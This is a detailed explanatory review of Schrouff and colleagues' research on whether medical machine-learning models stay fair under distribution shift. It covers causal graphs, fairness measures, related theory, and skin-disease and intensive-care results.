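# Schrouff and colleagues on whether machine-learning models stay fair when moved to new medical settings

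## The question, the paper's two versions and the terms it uses

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, asked whether a machine-learning model that is fair to patients in one hospital will also be fair in another. The question comes up often in medicine because data are scarce. Developers build a model from the few datasets they can get, each covering certain patients in certain places and years, and hospitals elsewhere then consider using it. Schrouff (2022), in *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift*, a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gave two reasons why such data can mislead. Hospitals serve different populations, and they may use different imaging equipment for the same procedure.

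The source data are the data used to develop a model, and the target data are the data from the new setting. A distribution shift is any difference between the statistical patterns of the two. Many researchers had already studied how shift affects a model's accuracy. Fairness needs separate study because overall accuracy can stay the same while the errors move from one group of patients to another. Fairness transfer means that a fairness property measured on the source data still holds on the target data. Schrouff and colleagues found that fairness did not transfer in either of the two medical cases they examined, a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs and one that predicts long stays in intensive care.

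Jessica Schrouff took a doctorate in electrical engineering with a focus on neuroscience. According to a King's College London biography, Schrouff joined Google in 2019 after postdoctoral work at University College London and Stanford. Schrouff was at Google Research when this work began. Schrouff's lecture slides, *Trustworthy AI*, list later posts at DeepMind and as Director of Responsible AI at the drug company GSK. Fourteen of the sixteen coauthors were at Google Research, Silvia Chiappa was at DeepMind, and Eva Schnider of the University of Basel took part as a Google intern.

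### From a workshop poster to a conference paper

The work first appeared as a poster, *Maintaining fairness across distribution shifts*, at the 2021 Women in Machine Learning workshop, which was attached to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, then a group of twelve, noted that fairness and robustness (a model's ability to keep working when the data change) tend to be treated as unrelated. They argued that a clinically plausible change of setting alters several parts of the data at once, whereas most available correction techniques assume it alters only one. They called this mismatch a "technical gap".

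In February 2022 the group, now seventeen people, posted a full preprint under almost the same title, which ended with the question "do we have viable solutions for real-world applications?" Schrouff and colleagues largely answered no, and their abstract described "technical, practical, and engineering gaps" hindering robustly fair models, meaning models that stay fair when the setting changes.

Schrouff explained two of these gaps in the summary, which came out that March. The technical gap is that methods which guarantee fairness in advance rest on assumptions too strong for most real settings. One method, for example, works only if the outcome is equally common in the old and new settings. The practical gap is that researchers still have to adapt existing techniques to harder prediction tasks, such as those that use a series of measurements taken over time. Schrouff did not mention the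 engineering gap by name, but she warned that if a model is re-tuned for each new setting, somebody must maintain a separate model for each one.

The version that appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2022 has the same seventeen authors, a new title and a different emphasis. Schrouff and colleagues now started from the premise that the success of any correction depends on the structure of the shift, and that researchers had paid little attention to identifying that structure in practice. They proposed statistical tests to identify it, which need a small sample of target data and a rough diagram of what causes what. They named this method as their main contribution in the paper's checklist. In February 2023 they updated the preprint to match, so it now has the revised text and the new title.

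In the first version, the authors had already compared source and target data variable by variable, using weights to even out differences such as those in age and sex, with the details in an appendix. For the revision, they wrote the procedure out as a general algorithm and checked it on data in which they had planted a shift. The revised procedure flagged fewer differences than the original tests in both the Colombian skin-disease data and the intensive-care data. The authors also moved the Colombian teledermatology cases from the appendix to the main skin-disease comparison, and moved the data from Australian skin cancer clinics, previously the main target data, to the appendix.

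The new emphasis makes the paper more useful but also slightly awkward, because a test that reveals the structure of a shift can guide the choice of a correction only if one exists for that structure. Schrouff and colleagues still held that current techniques often can't handle real clinical shifts, and in both versions they turned to remedies outside the algorithm, such as the choice of task and the collection of data.

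### Three measures of fairness

Schrouff and colleagues used three measures of fairness. Each compares groups of patients, such as age bands or recorded sexes, and is zero when there is no difference between them. A is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups the model is meant to treat fairly. X is the model's inputs, such as photographs or laboratory results, Y is the outcome to be predicted, and f(X) is the model's prediction. Some models also receive A as an input.

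The subgroup accuracy gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups:

maxₐ accuracy(a) − minₐ accuracy(a)

For skin conditions, where the model chooses among 27 categories, the authors mainly report top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the true condition is among the model's three highest-ranked predictions.

The demographic parity gap leaves aside whether the predictions are right. It is the highest average prediction in any group minus the lowest:

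maxₐ E[f(X) | A = a] − minₐ E[f(X) | A = a]

Here E[f(X) | A = a] means the average prediction for patients in group a. Suppose a model's average predicted probability of a long stay in intensive care is 0.30 for patients under 45, 0.42 for patients over 65, and between those values for patients of other ages. The gap is 0.12. Demographic parity is formally defined as statistical independence between the predictions and the attribute, and when it holds, the gap is zero.

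Equalized odds requires the same independence among patients who share a true outcome. The authors computed it for yes-or-no outcomes, coded 1 and 0. For each outcome y, the difference between groups is

G(y) = maxₐ E[f(X) | A = a, Y = y] − minₐ E[f(X) | A = a, Y = y]

and the equalized odds gap is the average of the two differences:

½ × (G(0) + G(1))

One compares the predictions for older and younger patients among those who stayed long, then among those who left early, and averages the results.

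Schrouff and colleagues give this definition in the supplement. The formula in their main text instead takes a single maximum and a single minimum over groups and outcomes together. This is probably a slip, because it would give the worst possible score to a perfect model, which predicts 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone who does not.

The measures can disagree even when a model makes no mistakes. In her lecture slides, Schrouff gives the example of an outcome that occurs in 40% of one group and 60% of another. A perfect model has accuracy and equalized odds gaps of zero, but its average predictions are 0.4 and 0.6, so its demographic parity gap is 0.2. Many diseases become more common with age, so a demographic parity gap between age groups is not by itself a fault in a medical model and may reflect a real difference between the patients. Schrouff and colleagues also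 concede that neither demographic parity nor equalized odds accounts for health equity or the social conditions that affect health.

### The causal graph and the kinds of shift

Schrouff and colleagues describe what differs between two hospitals with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A variable's causal parents are the variables with arrows into it. In the basic graph, the sensitive attribute A has arrows to both the inputs X and the outcome Y. For example, sex affects the inputs because men's skin is, on average, hairier than women's in photographs, and age affects the outcome because baldness is more common in older patients.

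The arrow between X and Y can run in either direction. In much of diagnosis, the disease produces the image or the symptoms, so the arrow runs from Y to X. The task is anti-causal because the model infers a cause from its effects. In much of risk prediction, the inputs are risk factors that help cause the outcome, so the arrow runs from X to Y and the task is causal.

Schrouff and colleagues draw these arrows from background knowledge, and a wrong arrow would undermine whatever they infer from the graph. They call their graphs illustrative and warn against medical use without validation. In the skin-disease graph, for example, they treat the task as anti-causal, meaning that the disease causes the image. But the labels are diagnoses that dermatologists made from the images, used in place of biopsy results, so the label is itself an effect of the image. In the paper's first version, they acknowledged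 that the same task can be causal with labels like these and anti-causal with biopsy results.

Following a framework by Joris Mooij, Sara Magliacane and Tom Claassen, the authors then add one more variable, S, for the setting. S = 0 marks the source data and S = 1 the target data. An arrow from S to a variable means that the distribution of that variable, given its causal parents, may change between the two settings. If there is no arrow, that distribution stays the same. For an anti-causal task such as the skin-disease one, the joint distribution of the data splits into three factors:

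P(A, Y, X | S) = P(A | S) × P(Y | A, S) × P(X | A, Y, S)

Each arrow from S leaves one of these factors free to change.

An arrow from S to A represents a demographic shift, a change in who the patients are. For example, the second hospital may see older patients.

An arrow from S to X represents a covariate shift. The inputs differ between the clinics even for patients of the same age and sex with the same disease, for instance because the second clinic uses a different camera or photographs the skin from a different angle.

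An arrow from S to Y represents a label shift, a change in how often the outcome appears among otherwise comparable patients. Schrouff and colleagues say this can happen because the disease is more common in one place or because the two places assign labels differently, for example if one relies on biopsies and the other on photographs. The graph uses the same arrow for both causes, although only the first is a difference in patients' health.

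A made-up example shows why the phrase "given its causal parents" matters. Suppose a skin condition affects 2% of patients under 65 and 10% of older patients in both hospitals. If older patients make up 10% of the source data and 40% of the target data, the overall frequency of the condition rises from 2.8% to 5.2%. The whole rise comes from the demographic shift. There is no label shift, because the rate within each age group is unchanged, but someone who compared only the overall rates would conclude that there was one. Schrouff and colleagues therefore reweight the data so that the causal parents match across the two settings before comparing the variable in question.

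Elsewhere in machine learning, "covariate shift" often means that only the distribution of the inputs changes. Schrouff and colleagues call that case an "exclusive covariate shift", and use "exclusive label shift" in the same way. Without "exclusive", each term refers to one component of a shift that may have other components.

A shift with more than one such component is a compound shift. It often arises when something not recorded in the data affects several variables at once. The paper's example is a new medical device. Its images may look different from those of older devices, which changes X. The device may also be easier to get for some demographic groups than for others, and within those groups for people who are healthier or sicker. If it mainly reaches healthier patients over 65, for example, the mix of ages in the data changes, which is a shift in A, and so does the frequency of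 disease at a given age, which is a shift in Y. All three factors in the product above then differ between source and target because of the new device alone.

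## Theory: which methods preserve fairness under which shifts

Whether fairness transfers depends on which variables the shift affects, which inputs the model uses and how fairness is measured. Schrouff and colleagues list three conditions under which a fairness measure stays the same in both settings. The conditions come mainly from *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Below, V stands for the inputs to the model f, ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given".

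### The conditions for fairness transfer

The error condition is

Y ⊥ S | V

Patients with the same inputs have the same probability of the outcome in either hospital. The model also makes the same prediction for them, so it is equally likely to be wrong about them in either hospital.

This fixes the error for given inputs, but the overall error rate can still change. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of clear photographs and 30% of blurred ones in both hospitals. If blurred photographs make up 10% of the source data and 50% of the target data, the overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Singh and colleagues can estimate the overall error in the target data when they have unlabelled target data, meaning inputs without outcomes. They do this by weighting each source patient according to how common such inputs are in the target data. The subgroup accuracy gap can also change even when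 the error condition holds, because the extra blurred photographs might come mostly from older patients.

The demographic parity condition is

V ⊥ S | A

A group's average prediction depends only on which inputs occur in that group and how often. If the inputs of patients over 65 have the same distribution in both hospitals, the predictions for those patients do too. The condition doesn't include the true outcome, Y, because demographic parity doesn't depend on it.

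The equalized odds condition applies the same reasoning to patients who share an outcome as well as a group:

V ⊥ S | Y, A

Patients over 65 with the disease must have the same distribution of inputs in both hospitals, and so must patients over 65 without it.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap can stay the same by chance. They also preserve a large gap just as well as a small one, so the developer still has to make the model fair on the source data.

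A change in how common a disease is can widen the demographic parity gap without changing the equalized odds gap. For example, a model might flag 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both a younger and an older group. In the source data, 20% of each group is sick, so the model flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of each. In the new setting, half of the older group is sick and nothing else has changed. The model now flags 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the older group and still 24% of the younger, so the demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 0.21. The equalized odds gap stays at 0 because the model still flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in each group.

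This is an exclusive label shift in an anti-causal task. The inputs of sick patients and of healthy patients have not changed, so the equalized odds condition holds. The older group now contains more sick patients, so its inputs as a whole have changed and the demographic parity condition fails. The error condition also fails. Among older patients whom the model flags, 67% were sick in the source data and 89% are sick now. Accuracy in the older group falls from 88% to 85%. A hospital would report a fairness failure if it audited this model for demographic parity, but not if it audited for equalized odds.

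### Choosing inputs that satisfy the conditions

Singh and colleagues turned the conditions into a feature selection method. It needs a causal graph and labelled source data, but no target data. The algorithm trains a model on each subset of the inputs and ranks the subsets by their error on the source data. It then picks the first subset in the ranking that, according to the graph, satisfies both the error condition and the condition for the chosen fairness measure, and trains a model on it with a fairness constraint. If no subset qualifies, it returns no model.

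Schrouff and colleagues' running example is diagnosing flu from age group, risk of exposure and body temperature. The clinics differ in their patients' ages and in how well they measure temperature. The algorithm drops temperature, which in a simulation kept accuracy stable but made the model less fair. Adding the fairness constraint restored its fairness.

Singh and colleagues proved that, for demographic parity and for equality of either the true positive or the true negative rate, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model across all target distributions that satisfy the conditions. Checking these conditions requires labelled target data, except for the demographic parity condition. Schrouff and colleagues' tests can help by using a small labelled sample to look for the arrows that would break the conditions.

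In their supplement, Schrouff and colleagues worked out which inputs feature selection would keep in simple graphs where A affects both X and Y. They used equalized odds for anti-causal tasks and demographic parity for causal ones. The symbol ∅ means no inputs are left.

| Task | Shift | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Demographic | {X} |
| Anti-causal | Covariate | {A} |
| Anti-causal | Label | ∅ |
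| Anti-causal | Compound | ∅ |
| Causal | Demographic | {X, A} |
| Causal | Covariate | ∅ |
| Causal | Label | ∅ |
| Causal | Compound | ∅ |

The top row seems incomplete, because with X alone the equalized odds condition holds but the error condition does not. If the target hospital has more older patients and older patients are more often sick, the same photograph is more likely to show disease there. Adding A to the inputs would satisfy both conditions.

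The {A} entry in the anti-causal covariate row is not much use either. A model that uses only age and sex must give everyone in a group the same prediction, so it could satisfy equalized odds exactly only by giving all groups the same prediction.

Under a compound shift with arrows into A, X and Y, the method leaves only a model that uses no information about the patient. The arrow into A is not a problem by itself, because both fairness conditions compare patients with the same A. The arrow into X rules out X, because its distribution now differs even among patients of the same age and sex with the same disease. The arrow into Y rules out A, because age and sex no longer predict the outcome in the same way. Every input can be ruled out even without an arrow into Y. In the intensive-care case, the type of unit affected patients' other illnesses and their treatments, which in turn affected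 both the remaining inputs and the outcome.

Fairness can still hold when the set is empty, because the method requires both a stable error and a stable fairness gap, and any label shift breaks the error condition. In the example of the older patients, feature selection would return nothing, yet equalized odds held. The same conditions imply that the demographic parity gap stays the same under an exclusive label shift in a causal task, since the inputs in each group are unchanged. Equalized odds can also hold under some compound shifts. In an anti-causal task, A and Y may both shift, provided that a patient with a given age, sex and disease still produces the same kind of image.

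Feature selection also works better for data such as laboratory tests, which can be dropped from a model one at a time, than for photographs, where dropping individual pixels makes little sense. For images, researchers have instead masked parts of the picture during training. Schrouff and colleagues consider this impractical because every training image needs a mask, and the technique comes with no guarantee.

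### Methods that use target data

Candice Schumann and colleagues proposed an adversarial method in 2019. While the main model learns to predict the outcome, auxiliary networks learn to predict the patient's group and the setting from the model's internal representation of the inputs. Training adjusts the representation to make those two predictions fail. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that this would give a fair model under an exclusive covariate shift in an anti-causal task, provided some labelled target data are available. If the demographics shift too, the method might still work by treating every combination of group and setting separately, but there can be far too many combinations to balance in a training batch. Four age bands, two sexes and ten hospitals make 80, and a batch may contain only a few dozen patients.

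For an exclusive label shift in an anti-causal task, Schrouff and colleagues point to a reweighting method that Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola published in 2018. It needs only unlabelled target data. Take the older group in the example again, and suppose that the new hospital knows the model flags 45% of them but not how many are sick. If π is the share who are sick, then

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45

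which gives π = 0.5. The developer can then give each sick patient in the older source group a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each healthy one a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and retrain the model with a fairness constraint.

The calculation assumes that the model still flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Suppose a new camera makes it flag 20% of the healthy, and about 42% of the older group is sick. The model again flags 45%, so the method again estimates that half are sick, and the mistake can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

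For an exclusive covariate shift in a causal task, Schrouff and colleagues suggest two classic remedies: reweighting the source data, or learning a representation that has the same distribution in both settings. These also need only unlabelled target data. They argue that fairness and robustness can be achieved separately in this case, because Y and A are both independent of the setting S given the inputs X. But the independence of A does not follow from the graph they describe, in which A and S both affect X. Suppose two hospitals have patients of the same ages, but blood pressure is higher at every age in the second. A high reading is then stronger evidence of old age in the first hospital than in the second, so age (A) still depends on the hospital (S) even when the reading (X) is known.

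Schrouff and colleagues also review methods that adapt a model to each new setting. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sorelle Friedler and Emile Givental used meta-learning, training a model on several related tasks so that it could adapt to a new one from a handful of labelled examples, with a penalty for violating demographic parity or equalized odds. Their method comes with no guarantee. In 2019 Luca Oneto and colleagues had the model learn a fair representation shared by several tasks, and proved that its fairness carries over to new tasks if the tasks are sufficiently alike. The developer still needs labelled target data to fine-tune the final classifier. Schrouff and colleagues think these two methods might partly remedy compound shifts, but doubt whether such techniques can handle sparse series of measurements like those in hospital records.

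Schrouff and colleagues find that making a model fair on the source data, with no further adjustment, provably keeps it fair in the new setting mostly when the shift is demographic.

Schrouff and colleagues tried this on the intensive-care model, but they did not run the methods designed for shift, from feature selection to fine-tuning. They compared each method's assumptions with the arrows in a causal graph, and where an assumption failed, they concluded that the method's guarantee no longer applied. That conclusion is sound, but a method may still help in practice without a guarantee. An arrow in the graph shows that something has changed but not by how much, and a slight change in the images may do very little harm. Guarantees can also reduce accuracy. In the flu simulation, the model built to withstand any shift lost accuracy unnecessarily when the shift was small.

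### Guarantees for limited shifts

Other researchers have proved guarantees for particular kinds or sizes of shift. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier assurances of fairness often become invalid when some subgroups become more or less common after deployment.

A demographic shift is the easiest case in Schrouff and colleagues' table, but whether fairness is preserved under one can depend on which groups are compared. Suppose a model flags 10% of younger and 40% of older patients of either sex, and men and women in the source data have the same ages. The gap in flag rates between the sexes is 0. If 20% of the men and 60% of the women in the target data are older, the model flags 16% of the men and 28% of the women, and the gap becomes 0.12. The gap between groups defined by both age and sex stays the same. The demographic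 parity condition protects that gap, but not the gap between men and women.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, took a different approach and calculated how bad a gap could become if the shift stays within a given size. Under label shift, equalized odds does not change. For demographic parity between two groups, their result is

target gap ≤ source gap + Σ_g B_g × |TPR_g − FPR_g|

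The sum runs over the groups. B_g is the largest possible change in the share of group g that is sick, and TPR_g and FPR_g are the shares of the group's sick and healthy patients that the model flags. In the example of the older patients, the bound is 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which equals the actual gap. But the bound does not depend on the direction of the changes. If half of the younger group had fallen sick as well, the bound would have been 0.42, while the true gap would have been 0.

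The formula gives a weaker guarantee of demographic parity for models that are better at separating the sick from the healthy, because the difference between their TPR and FPR is larger. The guarantee is perfect when the two rates are equal, as they are for a model that guesses at random.

Chen and colleagues also bounded the demographic parity gap for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for given inputs does not. The more unevenly the frequencies of different inputs change, the larger the gap can become. A group can add most to the gap when the model flags about half its members.

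Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with census data on about 1.6 million people in the 50 American states, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For changes between 2014 and 2018, which were closer to a label shift, the bound exceeded the real change in the gap between the sexes but was of the same order of magnitude. For differences between states, which were closer to a shift in the inputs, the demographic parity bound was useful only at some of the thresholds for classifying someone as a high earner. They say that adding the two bounds does not work for a compound shift, because it would require knowing the distribution halfway through the change.

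### Compound shifts and recent theory

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, state that most real-world shifts are compound. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, list 25 works on fairness under shift and place seven under "hybrid shift", their term for compound shifts. That count overstates the coverage, because Schrouff and colleagues' paper, one of the seven, diagnoses shifts but offers no new method for correcting them, and Chen and colleagues' paper, another of the seven, treats shifts in the inputs and in the labels one at a time.

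Newer work offers broader guarantees. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) is about auditing group fairness under shift using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a model as fair if its behaviour stays stable when the mix of groups changes. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%. This drop of 0.4 is the demographic parity gap, so a model whose overall rate stays constant has no gap. Taturyan and colleagues use this to train models whose guarantees hold for a range of group proportions, without knowledge of the target data.

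Their version for demographic parity assumes that only the group proportions change. Their version for equal opportunity (equalized odds only for people with a positive outcome) allows each group's share of those people to change, and with it the outcome rate in each group. Both versions assume that the distribution of inputs stays the same among people in the same group with the same outcome, so neither covers a switch to a new camera.

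*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the compound case. Schrouff and three co-authors from the fairness paper also worked on it. It considered a hidden characteristic, such as income, that affects both the inputs and the outcome. The two hospitals have the same hidden subgroups in different proportions. Nothing changes within a subgroup, but in the data as a whole both the inputs and their relation to the outcome change.

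Suppose that patients with certain symptoms have a 50% risk of disease in a poorer subgroup and a 10% risk in a richer one, and that these symptoms are equally common in both. If the poorer subgroup makes up 20% of source patients and 50% of target patients, the average risk among patients with these symptoms is 18% in the source and 30% in the target. A model trained on the source data would underestimate the target risk, and the usual corrections for covariate or label shift would not fix this error.

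Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved that one can recover the correct target risk without observing the subgroups, provided the source data include two extra variables. These are a "concept" that links the inputs to the outcome, such as a doctor's summary of an infection, and a proxy for the hidden subgroup, such as the region where the patient lives. The method uses them to reconstruct how the subgroups behave in the source data. It then estimates the subgroups' proportions in the target data from unlabelled inputs, much as the method of Lipton, Wang and Smola does, and reweights the predictions to match. Adapting to another hospital requires only its unlabelled inputs and no retraining.

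This handles one kind of compound shift, where a single hidden characteristic accounts for all the changes. A new camera would violate that assumption because it changes the images within every subgroup. The proof also concerns the most accurate prediction for the target hospital, not whether that prediction is fair.

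## Observation: fairness gaps in skin-disease and intensive-care models

The theory describes when a fairness gap can change but not how large the change is likely to be. Schrouff and colleagues measured the change for their skin-disease and intensive-care models. They developed each model on the source data without any fairness correction, then ran it unaltered on the target data.

### Skin conditions in the United States, Colombia and Australia

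The skin model sorts cases into 27 categories, 26 for common conditions and one for "other". It receives one to six photographs of the affected skin and the patient's age and sex. The source data came from 17 sites in two US states, through a teledermatology service in which dermatologists diagnose patients remotely from photographs. Schrouff and colleagues used 12,024 adult cases for training, 1,925 for tuning and 1,924 for testing. They trained ten copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much chance in training affected the results.

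Their two sets of target data were 1,843 teledermatology cases from Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives the top-3 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten copies.

| Age | US (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | no cases | 85.28 | no cases |
| 18–29 | 88.51 | 81.85 | 87.52 |
| 30–44 | 88.38 | 80.21 | 77.64 |
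| 45–64 | 88.89 | 74.68 | 68.39 |
| 65–89 | 87.84 | 68.98 | 66.20 |
| All patients | 88.52 | 79.35 | 70.87 |

Among adults, the model's performance gap between age groups is 1.05 points in the American source data, 12.9 in Colombia and 21.3 in Australia and New Zealand. A developer who looked only at the American results would have seen little reason to correct the model for age. In Australia and New Zealand, the model did almost as well on patients under 30 as it had in the source data, but its accuracy for patients over 65 fell by more than 21 points.

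Schrouff summarized the gap in the new settings as roughly 16 to 21 points. The lower figure probably includes the 544 Colombian children, for whom accuracy was 16.3 points higher than for the oldest patients. The children also raise the Colombian average, which would be about 77% without them.

The ten copies mostly agreed to within a point or two, but they were tested on the same patients, so their agreement doesn't show how much the results would vary with other patients. The source test set has only 194 patients over 65, and the Colombian data have 226. The 95% margin of error, roughly calculated from the group sizes, is about 5 points for the source gap, 7 for the Colombian gap and 2 for the Australian one. The model could therefore have had a moderate age gap in the United States that the test set was too small to reveal, but the Australian gap is far too large to be due to chance.

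The differences between the sexes were much smaller. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher for women in the source data and 2.3 points higher in Australia and New Zealand. In Colombia it was 0.8 points higher for men.

The age gap may arise because older patients have different diseases. Two skin cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, were more common in the Australian and New Zealand clinics than in the source data, while eczema and psoriasis were less common. If the model is worse at recognising cancers and older patients have more of them, accuracy will fall with age even if the model does equally well on young and old patients with the same disease.

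Schrouff and colleagues therefore also looked at conditions one at a time. For seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, accuracy differed by at most 4 points between age groups in the source data. In Australia and New Zealand, it differed by 32 points and was higher for older patients. For moles, accuracy fell with age in both datasets, with a gap of 24 points in the source data and 39 points in Australia and New Zealand. They saw similar patterns in Colombia and concluded that changes in how common the conditions are cannot be the whole explanation. They also warned that some of these groups contain few patients.

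The results for skin type are less certain. The source and Colombian data record it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1, the palest skin, to type 6, the darkest. Because types 1 and 6 were rare, Schrouff and colleagues combined the six types into three pairs and added a group for patients of unknown type. The largest accuracy gap between groups hardly changed, from 6 points in the source data to 5.5 in Colombia. But types 5 and 6 together had only 53 source patients and 131 Colombian ones, and accuracy for them varied widely between the ten copies of the model. This is too little evidence to say whether the model works equally well on dark skin, or whether moving it makes a difference. The Australian and New Zealand data do not include skin type.

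### Long stays in intensive care

The second study used MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boton between 2001 and 2012. The model uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. The source data cover 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma units. The target data cover 10,442 patients from the coronary care unit and the heart surgery recovery unit.

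All the patients were in the same hospital, so this is a smaller move than the one from American teledermatology to Australian cancer clinics. It is still realistic, because more than half of US hospitals with intensive care have a single unit for all critically ill patients, and a model built there might later be used in a specialist unit. The cardiac patients were older than those in the general units (median age 68 versus 62), and more of them were men (65% versus 50%).

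The model's input is 24 hourly summaries of each patient's medication, laboratory results and vital signs, drawn from 59,351 features. Schrouff and colleagues reported the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Group | General units (source) | Cardiac units (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 30–44 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| 45–64 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| 65 and over | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Women | 77.8 | 78.0 |
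| Men | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| All patients | 78.6 | 79.7 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, and the age gap stayed near 7 points. But the groups behind that gap changed, which a hospital tracking only the gap's size would have missed. In the general units, accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was nearly as low as for those over 65. In the cardiac units, it was among the highest, and only the over-65s were far behind. Accuracy for the youngest patients went from highest to third highest.

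The gap in accuracy between the sexes grew from 1.4 points to 2.7, but accuracy did not fall for either sex. It rose by 1.5 points for men and hardly changed for women. Whether this counts as a loss of fairness depends on whether fairness is judged by the difference between the groups or by how well the model serves the worse-off group.

The other two measures changed little. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.002 to 0.016 between the sexes and from 0.050 to 0.066 between age groups. The equalized odds gap did not change significantly for sex or age. The intensive-care results are therefore much weaker evidence than the dermatology results that an uncorrected model becomes less fair when it is moved to a new setting.

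### How the test for a shift works

Schrouff and colleagues also tested which parts of the data had changed. For each variable, they checked whether the change of setting affected it directly or only through the variables that cause it.

The developer uses the causal graph to list the variables that could carry an indirect effect. For the frequency of a skin condition, these are age and sex. The developer then trains a simple classifier to predict from these variables alone whether a patient belongs to the source or the target data. Each patient's weight is one divided by the estimated probability that the patient belongs to their actual dataset. Patients who are unusual for their dataset therefore count for more, and the two weighted datasets have the same mix of ages and sexes.

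The earlier example of two hospitals shows the effect. Older patients make up 10% of the source data and 40% of the target data, and the condition affects 2% of younger and 10% of older patients in both. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, an older patient has a 20% chance of being from the source, so an older source patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. A younger source patient gets 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. For target patients the weights are 1.25 and 2.5. Both weighted datasets are now 25% older patients, and the weighted frequency of the condition is

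0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

in each. If 20% of the older target patients had the condition instead, the weighted frequency in the target would be 6.5%, and the remaining difference would indicate a label shift.

The developer compares the two weighted averages with a t-test, which checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Because the weights are estimates, Schrouff and colleagues repeat the whole calculation on 100 random resamples of the data and combine the results into one p-value. They also recommend capping very large weights, since a few patients can otherwise dominate the average.

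Photographs contain too many pixels to test one by one, so Schrouff and colleagues train a separate model to predict the condition from the photographs. They compare its 27 predicted probabilities between the two datasets after matching age, sex and condition, and use a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. This method can detect a difference between cameras only if the difference changes those predictions.

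### Checking the test

Schrouff and colleagues first compared the source data with themselves, so any difference the test found was a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, they expected false alarms in about 5% of runs. The actual rate was between 2% and 8.5% for the frequencies of the 27 conditions, and between 2% and 7% for the photographs. The rate varied less across conditions when they used more patients to estimate the weights.

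They then deliberately created a shift by removing some of the younger acne patients, which raised the average age of the remaining acne patients by about ten years. The test correctly flagged changes in age and in the frequency of conditions, especially acne. It flagged no change in the photographs, which was also correct because the remaining acne patients' photographs were still typical for their age.

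In a last check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the condition labels at random. The test flagged changes in the frequency of 19 of the 27 conditions and none in the photographs. They count this as a success because they had not altered any photographs. But the test is supposed to compare photographs of patients with the same label, and after the shuffle, cases labelled "eczema" could show any of the 27 conditions. This looks more like a missed shift than a correct negative. The test compares averages over all the labels, so changes within individual labels can partly cancel out.

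### What had changed between the settings

In dermatology, the test found a compound shift, with direct changes in the patients' demographics, the frequency of conditions and the photographs.

The paper's first version used a slightly different weighting. In that version, Schrouff and colleagues found that the move to Australia and New Zealand brought significant differences in the frequency of 24 of the 27 conditions, and in 22 of the 27 predictions that summarised the photographs. For the move to Colombia, the counts were 8 and 10. The move to Australia and New Zealand also had the larger age gap, but two moves are too few to establish a pattern.

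The first version also used the Colombian results to look for the source of the age gap. For the 17 conditions where the tests had detected no change in frequency or appearance, the gap in accuracy was 4.1 points in the source data and 8.6 in Colombia. For the other 10, where the tests had detected a shift, it grew about twice as much, from 1.1 to 10.0. Schrouff and colleagues attributed the growth for the 17 conditions to noise, unrecorded variables or an interaction between age and sex.

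The intensive-care results are harder to interpret because the conclusions about two variables depend on the weighting method. In the final version, Schrouff and colleagues found that the type of unit directly affected patients' demographics, previous illnesses and treatments. They detected no direct effect on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on length of stay (p = 0.18). In the first version, they had reported direct effects on both. For length of stay, the p-value was 0.026 with one weighting method and below 0.00001 with another. For laboratory results and vital signs, the two methods gave 0.011 and 0.081, and only the first is below the usual threshold.

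The test found no effect on length of stay (p = 0.18), but this doesn't rule one out, and the test may have had little chance of detecting it. In the first version, a classifier correctly predicted a patient's type of unit 87% of the time from age, sex, previous illnesses and treatments, so most cardiac patients had few close counterparts in the general units. The weighted comparison then depends heavily on the few patients who do have counterparts, and random variation can hide even a substantial difference. A developer who treats the missing arrow as proof of no effect might therefore choose a method that fails under label shift.

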